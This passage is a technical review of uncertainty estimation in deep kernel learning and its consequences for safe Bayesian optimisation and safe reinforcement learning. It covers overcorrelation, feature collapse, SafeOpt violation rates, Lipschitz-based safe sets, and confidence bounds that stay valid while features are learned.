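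Two larger image tasks show how much depends on the training procedure. One was predicting a person's age from a photograph in the UTKFace dataset, and the other was classifying CIFAR-10 images. The smaller batches had 100 images, and the larger ones had 200 for UTKFace and 500 for CIFAR-10.

| Pretrained network with a Gaussian process on top | Test log likelihood, smaller batches | Test log likelihood, larger batches |
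|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, network fixed | −7.55 | −5.36 |
| UTKFace, network trained further | −4.74 | −10.43 |
| CIFAR-10, network fixed | −1.14 | −1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, network trained further | −1.13 | −1.45 |

Larger batches made the results worse only when the network was still trainable. The CIFAR-10 differences are far larger than the variation between runs. The UTKFace differences are less certain, because the averages cover three runs and have standard errors of up to 4.8.

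The CIFAR-10 experiment also shows that average calibration error can stay the same while a model's mistakes become more confident. For the networks trained further, the average error was 0.15 with both batch sizes. But on misclassified images, the larger batches lowered the typical probability given to the correct class from 0.5% to 0.13%.

### The dispute over the mechanism

Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who named deep kernel learning, accept the proposition in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) but reject the conclusion that Ober and colleagues drew from it. They point out that the same argument would apply to an ordinary squared exponential kernel, where increasing the length scale makes all the points more correlated and reduces the determinant. If the determinant dominated, training would always choose enormous length scales and Gaussian processes would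 fit almost straight lines, which doesn't happen in practice.

The reason is that the optimal s² depends on the kernel and the data. Substituting its formula into the complexity penalty gives

(N/2) log[yᵀ(K̂ + λ̂I)⁻¹y / N] + ½ log det(K̂ + λ̂I).

The proposition only moves the data fit into the first term. A kernel that correlates points with very different outputs needs a large s², which can increase the first term by more than the smaller determinant reduces the second. Wilson and colleagues conclude that training still balances fit against complexity, and that the formula doesn't imply strong overcorrelation.

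Each side is right about something, as a small example with four noise-free observations of 1, 1, −1 and −1 shows. The table compares three kernels, each with its best s², and gives the change in log marginal likelihood relative to the first row.

| Correlations | Best s² | Change due to s² | Change due to the determinant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 between points with equal values, otherwise none | 0.50 | +1.4 | +3.9 | +5.3 |
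| 0.99 between all points | 100 | −9.2 | +6.2 | −3.0 |

As Wilson and colleagues say, correlating all points equally lowers the marginal likelihood. But a network can raise it by correlating only the points with equal target values, however far apart they are in the original input space. A length scale can't select points this way because it changes all distances by the same factor.

A network can raise the marginal likelihood even by correlating points with different values, if it first arranges them so that the values vary smoothly. Suppose it maps five inputs to features proportional to their outputs, and these features are already close together compared with the length scale. Without noise, halving their spread adds about 3.5 to the log marginal likelihood. If the outputs instead vary irregularly along the feature axis, halving the spread subtracts about 6.9. Correlations can therefore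 approach one in a deep kernel while an ordinary kernel keeps a moderate length scale.

So the two sides agree on the proposition, and Wilson and colleagues are right that it doesn't by itself imply overcorrelation. Ober and colleagues had acknowledged the role of data fit, writing that the kernel would increase the correlations while disturbing the fit as little as possible, but their formula omits the dependence of s² on the kernel. Their experiments remain the stronger evidence for the mechanism. The reply contains no new experiments and doesn't explain the correlations in the one-dimensional problem or the poor test scores.

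The remaining disagreement is about training. Wilson and colleagues write that full-batch training regularly works well, even on small data sets, and that minibatches are often unnecessary. They list options including pretraining the network and freezing it, fine-tuning a pretrained network, and adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They accept that the marginal likelihood can lead to overfitting, but say it can also lead to underfitting.

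For underfitting, they recommend the conditional marginal likelihood, which is the probability of some of the data given the rest. They cite experiments by Lotfi and co-authors in which it improved deep kernels, especially with few data points. Ober (2022) objected in his thesis, *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, that those experiments trained each model for only 100 steps, far too few to reach an optimum. The one-dimensional problem above used 10,000 steps.

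Ober also explains why weight decay does little for a deep kernel. Weight decay shrinks the features, but the base kernel's length scale can shrink by the same factor, which leaves the correlations unchanged. In the UCI experiments, the deep kernels overfitted despite a small weight decay.

### Feature collapse

Overcorrelation among the training points is more dangerous because σ can also become small away from them. The network maps untried inputs to features, and if it maps one close to measured inputs, σ becomes small there whatever the true value is, as in the earlier example with two inputs.

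van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied this effect, which they call feature collapse. In one illustration, they trained a network to separate two clusters of points in the plane. It squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. No Gaussian process that receives only the features can detect that such a point is unusual.

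They also give an informal proof that a deep kernel's marginal likelihood can grow without limit if the network may map points arbitrarily close together. The proof assumes that s² is at its optimum and uses only the determinant, so Wilson and colleagues' objection applies here too. The conclusion still holds if the network is flexible enough and the noise is negligible. If the features are proportional to the outputs, as in the five-point example, squeezing the features together raises the marginal likelihood without limit whenever there are more than three distinct outputs. Real networks have limited flexibility, which keeps the marginal likelihood finite.

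Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the effect on images by training deep kernels on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and testing them on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC |
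|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel SV-DKL, unconstrained network | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| Deep kernel GPDNN, unconstrained network | 93.7% | 0.876 |
| SV-DKL, distance-preserving network | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| GPDNN, distance-preserving network | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ordinary classifier, no Gaussian process | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 96.6% | 0.967 |

The first row shows that a model can be accurate and still fail to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. However, the constrained model was a Wide ResNet, while the unconstrained one was a VGG-19 network. The ordinary classifier in the table was also a Wide ResNet, and it reached 0.932 without any constraint or Gaussian process, so much of the improvement may come from the architecture.

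Like the rank correlation in the earlier tests on atomic forces, AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, not on their size. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that test log likelihood isn't a useful measure of feature collapse, because it covers only inputs that resemble the training data.

### Last-layer models in gaps between data

A Bayesian last layer is equivalent to a deep kernel with a linear base kernel, so training it by marginal likelihood carries the same risks. A simpler cause of overconfidence is that training can discard features that matter only where there are no data, because those features don't help fit the training data.

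For example, suppose a network learns the features 1 and x from 50 measurements at x = −1 and 50 at x = 1. With λ = 1 and a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, σ is 0.14 at the measured inputs and 0.10 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap. The model's uncertainty is lower where it has no data because all straight lines that fit both ends also agree in between. A third feature that is 1 at x = 0 and 0 at both ends would raise σ at x = 0 to about 1. But this feature doesn't affect the predictions at the measured inputs, so it changes neither the squared error nor the marginal likelihood.

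If the true function is a straight line, the small σ in the gap is correct. But the data are also consistent with a function that drops sharply in the gap, and the two learned features rule out that drop in advance.

Ober and Rasmussen found in 2019 that such last-layer models need considerable tuning to do well at regression, more than fully Bayesian networks need for comparable results. Thakur and co-authors reported in 2020 that last-layer models are overconfident where data are scarce. The 2025 and 2026 calibration results described earlier, for linearised networks and last-layer models, are averages over test points from the same source as the training data, so overconfidence in a gap in the data would hardly affect them.

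### Training in small batches or on other data

Training on minibatches is the easiest remedy. It improved the deep kernel's test score on all five UCI data sets, while lowering its marginal likelihood on four. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernels work in practice largely because the randomness of small batches keeps training from fully maximising the marginal likelihood. This protection depends on the batch size, which the engineer must tune. Even with minibatches, the deep kernel scored worse than an ordinary Gaussian process on Boston and Protein.

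Freezing the network after pretraining stops the marginal likelihood from changing the features. Only the few parameters of the base kernel are left to fit, and for those the complexity penalty usually prevents overfitting. But a network pretrained to predict outputs can also discard differences between inputs, so the features may have collapsed before they are frozen. In the image experiments, the network and the Gaussian process also used the same training data, so the features still depended on the noise in that data.

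Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, avoid this dependence by learning the features from many related tasks. They choose features that let a Gaussian process, fitted to a few measurements from one task, predict the rest of that task well on average across tasks. For a new task, they adjust only the base kernel's parameters. The features are then independent of the noise in the new measurements, as they were for the robot that trained on simulated payloads, but the adjusted kernel parameters still depend on that noise. Because the features are chosen for their average performance, they may also miss distinctions that an unusual molecule or robot requires but none of the earlier tasks did.

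### Networks that preserve distances

Another approach is to prevent the network from mapping distant inputs to nearby features. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP; Liu et al., 2020) and deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE; van Amersfoort et al.) both do this with residual layers, which compute x + h(x), where h is learned. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights so that h stretches distances by at most a factor c. If c is less than 1, the layer multiplies the distance between two different inputs by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c, so it can't map them to the same point.

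The guaranteed minimum becomes very small with several layers. In their low-dimensional examples, van Amersfoort and colleagues used four layers with c = 0.95, which gives a minimum of 0.05⁴, so the network could still shrink a distance by a factor of 160,000. On CIFAR-10 they set c to 3, the lowest value that kept accuracy high, but the argument gives no minimum when c is above 1. They also acknowledge that the steps that reduce image resolution don't preserve distances, and that the resulting uncertainty "is not guaranteed to be correct". The constraint seems to work better in practice than its theory can explain.

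SNGP and DUE differ in the last layer. SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with a finite number of random Fourier features, which makes it a kind of Bayesian last layer. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained both methods on data with a wide gap. With 1,000 points, SNGP's uncertainty interval was wide inside the gap. With a million points, it was as narrow there as next to the data, because the points outside the gap had determined all the weights. DUE summarises the data with a small set of representative points and keeps the original kernel, and its interval stayed wide in the gap. Yet both methods had an average calibration error of 0.018 on CIFAR-10.

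DUE's uncertainty is useful for deciding when to ask for help. In a medical benchmark with about 750 patients, the model predicted how much each would benefit from a treatment. When it referred a random 10% of cases to an expert, its error on the rest was 0.91. Referring the 10% with the largest uncertainty instead reduced the error to 0.48. Like AUROC, this test shows only that the uncertainties are in a sensible order, so the intervals could still be too narrow.

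Preserving distances also removes part of the benefit of learned features. In the earlier example of a robot with ten settings, only one of which determines whether it falls, a good network would ignore the other nine. A network that must preserve all distances can't, so the algorithm would have to explore many combinations of settings that make no difference. The constraint also doesn't provide a valid norm bound B for the trained kernel, and the features still depend on the noise.

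### Averaging over many networks

Full Bayesian inference treats every weight as uncertain, so its predictions average over many networks that fit the data. These networks often disagree where there are no data. If two equally probable networks predict 1 and −1 at an untried input, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the combined standard deviation is about 1. Maximising the marginal likelihood would select only one of the networks, giving a standard deviation of 0.1.

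Ober and colleagues tested this on the one-dimensional problem with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the distribution of the weights given the data. The overfitting disappeared, even on a smaller subset of the points. The uncertainty outside the range of the data was larger than that of the ordinary Gaussian process.

This method is too slow for large image sets, so experiments on those sets used a faster approximation that adds noise to ordinary training steps. On UTKFace, the deep kernel's test log likelihood rose from −4.74, the best result with the usual training, to 0.42. The plain network improved from −48.7 to 0.39, so nearly all of the gain came from averaging over networks, not from the Gaussian process. On CIFAR-10, averaging helped the deep kernel only slightly, raising its log likelihood from −1.13 to −1.11 and reducing its calibration error from 0.15 to 0.13.

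The sampled networks may also miss important possibilities, particularly with the method that needs less compute. If every sampled network maps an unsafe input to the same features as a safe one, averaging them does not reduce the overconfidence. Even exact Bayesian inference gives correct coverage only on average over functions drawn from the prior, whereas the kernel confidence bound covers every function with norm at most B.

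## Has overconfident uncertainty caused safety violations?

Overconfident uncertainty has caused safety violations, at least in simulations with ordinary kernels. When SafeOpt runs with a guessed confidence multiplier β, or with a norm bound B that is too small, it tries unsafe inputs far more often than its guarantee allows. The evidence for neural networks is weaker. In some experiments with learned models, failures increase when the engineer deliberately ignores the model's uncertainty, but none of these experiments seems to show violations from overconfidence that arose during training. The remaining evidence is that the models' intervals are poorly calibrated, which doesn't establish that an algorithm would have acted on the intervals that missed the true value.

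### SafeOpt with a guessed multiplier

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt replaces the proven β with a heuristic, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The proven value is often so large that the algorithm can't explore, and calculating it requires a norm bound. But a constant has no guarantee, and engineers can't tune it by trial and error because the first experiment already has to be safe.

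*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* first tested the intervals on their own, using 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets from each. The Gaussian process had the correct kernel, and β was 2. On average, the interval missed part of the function in 27% of the runs. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, close to the maximum of 45 for this average, so the interval must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. The published paper gives the domain as [0, 1], but the 2024 preprint describes taking measurements from [0, 1] and checking the interval over [−2, 2]. If the preprint is right, many of the failures may lie where there were no data.

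They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. Where they calculated β from a norm bound, they set δ = 0.01, which allows violations in at most 1% of runs. The last row shows results for their own algorithm, which doesn't use β for safety.

| Safety rule | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
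|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| β calculated with B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| β calculated with B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| β calculated with B = 20 (too large) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz bound only | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

In the second row, the average violation rate is within the permitted 1%, but one function led to violations in 13% of its runs. A valid confidence bound limits the failure probability for every function with norm at most B, so a low average doesn't show that a bound is valid. An engineer has only one robot, and its function may be one that often leads to violations.

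The correct bound prevented all violations, but in 30% of runs the algorithm never started exploring. This gives engineers a reason to choose a smaller β.

These rates may be too low for the version of SafeOpt popular in robotics, which Fiedler and colleagues didn't test. The version they tested calculates intervals only at inputs already in the safe set, then extends the set using a correct limit on the function's slope. The robotics version uses no slope limit and applies the interval directly to untried inputs, where a σ that is too small can do more damage.

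### Why engineers can't supply the norm bound

The obvious remedy, calculating β properly, requires a valid upper bound B on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently derive a numerical value for such a bound from realistic knowledge of a non-trivial system. The available formulas generally need exact values of the unknown function, and calculations at finitely many inputs give only lower bounds on the norm.

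Engineers often know roughly how fast a quantity can change, but this doesn't determine the norm. For a sine wave on a circular domain with a squared exponential kernel of length l, raising the frequency from 2/l to 6/l while cutting the amplitude to a third leaves the steepest slope unchanged but makes the norm about a thousand times larger. A small, fast ripple that an engineer would hardly notice can therefore dominate B.

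Choosing a very large B isn't a practical solution either. Doubling the correct value stopped exploration in two thirds of the runs, and without a way to estimate the norm, an engineer can't tell which values are cautious. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a summary for control engineers, states that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't be made reliably safe in practice while their safety depends on B.

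### A safe set that doesn't use σ

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), keeps the Gaussian process for choosing experiments but not for deciding what is safe. It assumes that the function changes by at most L per unit of distance and that the noise is never larger than E. After measuring y at an input x', it adds every input x with

y − E − L·d(x, x') ≥ h

to the safe set, where d is the distance and h the safety threshold. The proof takes one line: the true value at x' is at least y − E, and the function can fall by at most L·d(x, x') on the way to x. With h = 0, y = 0.5, E = 0.1 and L = 2, every input within a distance of 0.2 is safe. This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

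The engineer can now tune β freely, even during the run, because it only affects which safe input the algorithm tries next. If a neural network replaced the Gaussian process, it too would only affect that choice, so its overconfidence could waste experiments but couldn't cause a violation. However, the learned features wouldn't help establish which inputs are safe. In the example of a robot with ten settings, only one of which matters, each measurement establishes safety over the same distance in all ten directions unless the engineer already knows which settings to ignore.

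The guarantee also depends on a valid L. An engineer might obtain one from physics or an accurate simulator, but estimating it from measurements would require experiments that already have to be safe. In the tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added a margin. The zero in the table therefore follows from the proof, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when L is wrong. LoSBO is also not guaranteed to explore enough. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to do so in some contrived cases, although they saw none in their experiments.

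### Length scales that are too long

A length scale l that is too long reduces σ. If the algorithm makes a noise-free measurement at a distance of 0.5 from an untried input, a squared exponential kernel gives a σ at that input of 0.47 when l = 1 and 0.12 when l = 4. A network that shrinks the distance between two inputs to a quarter has the same effect on σ as quadrupling l, so experiments with wrong length scales are relevant to deep kernels. Unlike a length scale, which changes all distances equally, a network can shrink some distances and leave others unchanged.

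Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function's violation rate can't be lower than the overall rate.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, studied length scales fitted by marginal likelihood. With few data, short and long length scales can explain the observations about equally well, and the fit may select one that is too long. Their method finds a range that contains the length scales with 95% probability, given the data and a prior, and computes σ using the shortest length scales in that range.

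Capone and colleagues also treated the signal and noise variances as uncertain in their experiments, so the settings in the table include all three. The table shows how often test outputs fell outside the intervals. The Boston dataset contains house prices, and the Sarcos dataset contains robot arm measurements with 21 inputs.

| Data and number of training points | Fitted settings | Average over plausible settings | Most cautious plausible settings |
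|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston, 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Wine quality, 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos, 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos, 10,000 | 97% | not tested | 1% |

These intervals extend only 1.41σ on each side, because Capone and colleagues multiply σ by √β and set β to 2. Even a calibrated Gaussian interval of this width would miss 16% of the time. The test outputs also contain noise, which an interval for the true function doesn't have to cover. As data accumulate, σ shrinks but the noise doesn't, which may help explain why the Boston results got worse with more data. Still, the Sarcos intervals improved greatly with the more cautious settings, so the fitted settings must have been a large part of the problem there. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the length scales from that of the two variances.

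The method's guarantee requires a much larger multiplier, which includes the term 2‖y‖/σₙ, where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise. For 100 observations of size 1 and a noise level of 0.1, this term alone is 200. Capone and colleagues considered such values impractical and used the same small constant for all methods, so no proof covers the results in the last column either.

They also simulated a robot arm whose controller had learned from ten measurements. The arm followed its target within the required error with their σ, but not with the two other methods. This result shows whether the arm met a performance limit, not how many unsafe inputs were tried.

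*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a method that keeps the fraction of unsafe trials below a chosen target even when the length scale is wrong, but the method has to permit some violations.

### Why exploration makes the errors worse

An error in σ does little harm in the middle of the safe set, where the true values are far above the threshold, but at the edge it can lead the algorithm to try an unsafe input. Safe exploration algorithms deliberately sample there. Among the inputs whose measurement could enlarge the safe set or improve the best value found, SafeOpt picks the one with the widest confidence interval.

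Suppose 20 untried inputs each have a true value of −0.1, the safety threshold is 0, and the prediction errors are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 0.2. With β = 2 and a correct σ of 0.2, an input enters the safe set only if its prediction is at least 0.4, which requires an error of at least 0.5. The probability of this is 0.6% for one input and 12% for at least one of the 20. If the model's σ is only 0.05, a prediction of 0.1 is enough, and the probabilities rise to 16% and 97%.

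*Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) acknowledges the problem for safe active learning, which aims to learn a function accurately without taking unsafe measurements. The algorithm requires a predicted safety probability of 97.7%, but this probability is for a randomly drawn input, and the algorithm chooses its inputs. The method also refits the kernel's parameters during learning, which lets the kernel depend on the noise. In the authors' experience, refitting still worked better than keeping the parameters fixed.

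In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule for selecting actions. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that optimises its policy against a learned model can exploit the model's mistakes. The policy may then look rewarding and safe only because the model is wrong.

SafeOpt can't easily recover from these mistakes, because once an input enters its safe set, it stays there even if later measurements show that it is unsafe. A small σ also makes the algorithm less likely to measure that input, so it may not collect the data that would reveal the error.

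### When a learned model decides what is safe

Perhaps the clearest evidence with learned features comes from Lew and colleagues' simulated robot, which succeeded far less often when the planner ignored uncertainty in the last layer's weights. Ignoring uncertainty is an extreme form of overconfidence, but the experimenters imposed it. A run could also fail because the robot didn't reach the goal, so a failure was not necessarily a safety violation.

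*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, ICLR 2025) tests both Gaussian processes and network ensembles. The agent earns rewards and incurs costs, such as 1 for each collision, and must keep the expected total cost of an episode below a limit. This requirement is weaker than never trying an unsafe input, because a policy that occasionally collides can still meet it. ActSafe permits a policy only if its expected cost stays below the limit under every model of the dynamics consistent with its intervals. Among the permitted policies, it first chooses those that visit uncertain states, then switches to maximising reward.

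The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode satisfies the cost limit. It requires a model that is well calibrated in the same strong sense as before, meaning that its intervals hold everywhere and in every episode. For a Gaussian process, this calibration follows from an assumed norm bound. For Bayesian neural networks, As et al. suggest recalibrating the model but don't prove that recalibration is enough to meet the requirement.

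ActSafe ran ten episodes of exploration with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart, and incurred no safety costs. A version that planned only with the mean prediction did incur them, as did an exploration algorithm without safety constraints.

For control from camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of recurrent networks. According to the paper, safety is impractical with a randomly initialised network and no prior knowledge, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. This data also calibrated the model. On three navigation tasks, with ten random seeds each, ActSafe then had much lower costs than three other reinforcement-learning algorithms. On harder versions with sparse rewards, it exceeded the cost limit only once.

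These results are encouraging, but they don't test calibration. The competing algorithms also differ in how they optimise the policy, and the published curves show average costs rather than how often the ensemble wrongly approved a policy. The practical version treats the ensemble members as the complete set of possible models, so the theorem, taken literally, would require one of the trained networks to match the true dynamics exactly.

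A small ensemble can miss the worst case even when its spread is correct. Suppose the true cost and the predictions of five networks are independent draws from the same distribution. The true cost is then higher than all five predictions with probability 1/6.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many samples a proof would need. Two of them also worked on ActSafe. They draw M functions from a Gaussian process before seeing any data and require a policy to be safe under all of them, with a margin. The guarantee holds if at least one sample is close enough to the true dynamics. For a system with n state variables, this has probability at least 1 − δ if

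M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where φ is larger when the sample has to be closer. Even with φ = 0, one state variable and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 4 samples for B = 1 but about 1.6 × 10²² for B = 10, the norm in the SafeOpt experiments. Vignola and colleagues describe this as a worst-case requirement and report that far fewer samples work in practice. They also tested a version with neural ensembles, but the theorem covers only Gaussian processes with a known norm bound. They note that earlier methods, including ActSafe, lose their original guarantees when they approximate the worst case.

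No published experiment appears to have counted unsafe trials while a deep kernel, trained on the data collected so far, chooses each trial. Work on safe Bayesian optimisation and safe active learning mostly uses ordinary kernels. Stenger and colleagues point out that controller tuning lacks standard benchmark problems, which makes violation rates hard to compare between studies.

### From poor calibration to violations

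Without such counts, the main evidence against learned features is poor calibration, for example that of the deep kernels on the Boston data and in one of Reed and colleagues' control problems. Errors that large could easily lead to unsafe trials in safe exploration.

A wrong interval doesn't always lead to an unsafe action, because it can miss the true value on the harmless side or at an input the algorithm never considers. With β = 2, Fiedler and colleagues' intervals missed part of the function in 27% of data sets, while SafeOpt tried an unsafe input in about 4% of runs. The two tests used different data, so these rates are only roughly comparable. Capone and colleagues write that most algorithms of this kind have performed satisfactorily in practice even when their error bounds didn't strictly hold.

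### An experiment that would settle the question

The SafeOpt experiments could be repeated with learned features. The functions, noise, safety threshold, starting points and choice of β would stay the same, and only the model would change:

1. a Gaussian process with the correct kernel
2. a Gaussian process with a fitted length scale
3. a deep kernel retrained after every measurement
4. the same network trained on separate data and then frozen
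5. a Bayesian last layer on each of these two networks
6. an ensemble of networks

The main result would be the fraction of runs with at least one unsafe trial, reported separately for each function. Showing with 95% confidence that this fraction is below 1% for one function takes about 300 runs without a violation. With 100 functions and 20 measurements per run, a model that is retrained after every measurement would have to be trained 600,000 times. This is feasible for small networks but takes a lot of compute for large ones.

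To identify the cause, the experimenter would record μ, σ and the true value at each unsafe input, then recalculate the lower confidence bound using σ from the correct kernel. If the larger σ would have excluded the input, overconfidence caused the violation. If not, the prediction was too far off. The experimenter should also report how far each safe set grew, because a model whose safe set never grows beyond its starting points will have no violations.

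## Can a bound stay valid while the features are still being learned?

A confidence bound can stay valid while a network is still learning its features, but every known method has a drawback. The algorithm can collect fresh measurements each time the features change, widen its intervals to cover every feature map that training might select, or compute its uncertainty from a fixed kernel. All three still require an assumption about how complex the true function is. Conformal methods avoid that assumption, but their guarantees are too weak to rule out unsafe trials.

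| Approach | Realizability | Norm bound | Independence from past noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data after each refit | assumed for the new features | assumed for the new features | restored |
| Union bound over M feature maps | assumed | assumed | restored, at a cost of log M |
| Kernel over the network's weights | assumed: some network equals the true function | follows from realizability | restored |
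| Norm estimation | assumed | estimated | not addressed |
| Conformal recalibration | not needed | not needed | replaced by an assumption about sampling |
| Network outside the certificate | assumed for a fixed kernel | assumed for a fixed kernel | restored |

### Fresh data after each refit

The simplest remedy is to stop using measurements in the bound once they have influenced the features. The engineer trains the network on all the data so far, freezes it, and computes μ, σ and β from later measurements only. The frozen features don't depend on the noise in those later measurements, so the martingale argument of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applies. The algorithm may still choose each new input based on the new results.

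The drawback is that each refit resets σ to its starting value, and only new measurements can reduce it. The algorithm can collect them safely because the old model's intervals remain valid. It can also keep every input that any of the models has certified, provided that all their bounds hold simultaneously. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among ten models achieves this, and raises β only from 1.42 to 1.48 in the opening example. If the engineer refits after 100, 200, 400 measurements and so on, the first 25,000 measurements require only eight refits.

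Fresh data restore only the third condition. The new features still need their own values of B and ε, although t in the ε√t term now counts only the fresh measurements.

### Choosing among a fixed list of feature maps

Suppose the engineer prepares M feature maps before the experiment, for example by training networks on M different simulators. Each map is fixed in advance, so the usual bound applies to it. If each bound may fail with probability δ/M, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The algorithm can then use all the data to choose a map and can switch maps at any time. Even choosing the map that best fits the noise does no harm. The multiplier becomes

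β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ) + log M)).

With the other values as in the opening example, β rises from 1.42 to 1.56 for 1,000 maps and to 1.68 for a million.

Every map that the algorithm uses must be able to represent the true function with norm at most B. Maps that it never uses don't matter, so the list can be very long. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings. For this list, log M is about 222,000 and β is about 68, whatever the training procedure. To certify an input with a prediction of 0.25 and a threshold of 0, the algorithm would need σ below 0.0037, which takes about 73,000 measurements at that input when λ = 1. Dependence on the noise therefore increases β by a finite amount, even for a fully trained network. But the engineer would still have to show that the network selected by training satisfies the norm bound.

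If instead only one of the maps can represent the function and the engineer doesn't know which, the algorithm must take the union of the candidates' intervals and treat an input as safe only if it is safe under every candidate. This needs no log M, because only the correct candidate's interval has to hold. In the earlier example with a prediction of 0.25, one kernel gave a lower limit of 0.18 and the other −0.03, so the union's lower limit is −0.03 and the input stays outside the safe set.

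A single kernel on the list can stop exploration entirely if it treats all inputs as unrelated, because a measurement at one input then cannot certify any other. Data rarely rule out such a kernel, since measurements fall outside its wide intervals much less often than they fall outside narrow ones.

Another option is to start with a simple kernel, then gradually shorten its length scale and raise B until its RKHS contains the true function. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause did this for Bayesian optimisation in 2019. However, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that their work includes no proof of safety and no criterion for when the space is large enough.

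### A kernel over the network's weights

So far, the network has been a feature map that changes during training. Oliveira (2026), in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, constructs a different feature map that stays fixed during training. The resulting bound covers finite-width networks, and its proof, unlike the neural bandit proofs, doesn't approximate them by linear models.

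Let g(x, θ) be the output of a network with weights θ. Oliveira uses the function g(x, ·) as the feature vector of x. This function gives the output at x for every possible setting of the weights, so it depends on the architecture but not on the data.

The next step is to choose a kernel k_Θ that compares weight vectors and whose RKHS contains all these functions. By the reproducing property,

g(x, θ) = ⟨k_Θ(·, θ), g(x, ·)⟩.

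The network is therefore linear in the new features, and training changes only the first factor. The features define a kernel on the inputs,

k_G(x, x') = ⟨g(x, ·), g(x', ·)⟩.

The RKHS of k_G contains every network with this architecture. A network with weights θ has norm at most √k_Θ(θ, θ), which is 1 for a standard Matérn kernel. So if the true function is one of these networks (realizability), its norm is at most 1 and the engineer doesn't have to guess B. The features are also independent of the noise, so under realizability this construction meets all three conditions.

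#### The theorem

In each round, the algorithm draws new random weights θ₀ and trains the network by minimising

½λ‖g_θ − g_θ₀‖² + ½ Σ (g(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)²,

where g_θ is the function computed by the network with weights θ and the norm is that of k_G. The penalty keeps the trained function close to its random starting point. Oliveira allows λ to grow over time and also covers other strongly convex losses, but the result is simplest for a constant λ and squared error.

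Let k be any kernel that dominates k_G, meaning that k − k_G is itself a valid kernel, and compute σ and the kernel matrix K from k. If the true function f is one of the networks, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every input and in every round,

|f(x) − g(x, θ)| ≤ 2βσ(x), with β = ‖f − g_θ₀‖ + (R/√λ)√(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)).

This is the bound for fixed features, except that the distance from f to the random starting network replaces B and there is an extra factor of 2.

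To see where the 2 comes from, let ĝ be the function with the lowest loss in the whole RKHS. The loss is convex in the function, although not in the weights, so the usual argument shows that ĝ is within βσ of f. The trained network may differ from ĝ, because networks make up only a small part of the RKHS. But f is itself a network, so the best network's loss is no higher than f's. Strong convexity then implies that the best network is within βσ of ĝ, and therefore within 2βσ of f.

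The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum, but the proof requires only a loss no higher than the true function's. If training stops at a loss that exceeds the true function's by e, the same argument holds with the second β replaced by √(β² + 2e/λ). With β = 1.4 and λ = 1, e = 10 would raise that term from 1.4 to 4.7. The engineer can't measure e directly because the true function's loss is unknown.

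The penalty also differs from ordinary weight decay towards the starting weights, which corresponds to a linear kernel k_Θ whose RKHS contains only models that are linear in their weights. The exact RKHS distance is generally hard to compute for a nonlinear network, so Oliveira replaces it with an upper bound calculated from k_Θ(θ, θ₀). With a Matérn kernel, this penalty levels off and never exceeds λ, however far the weights move.

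#### How wide are the intervals?

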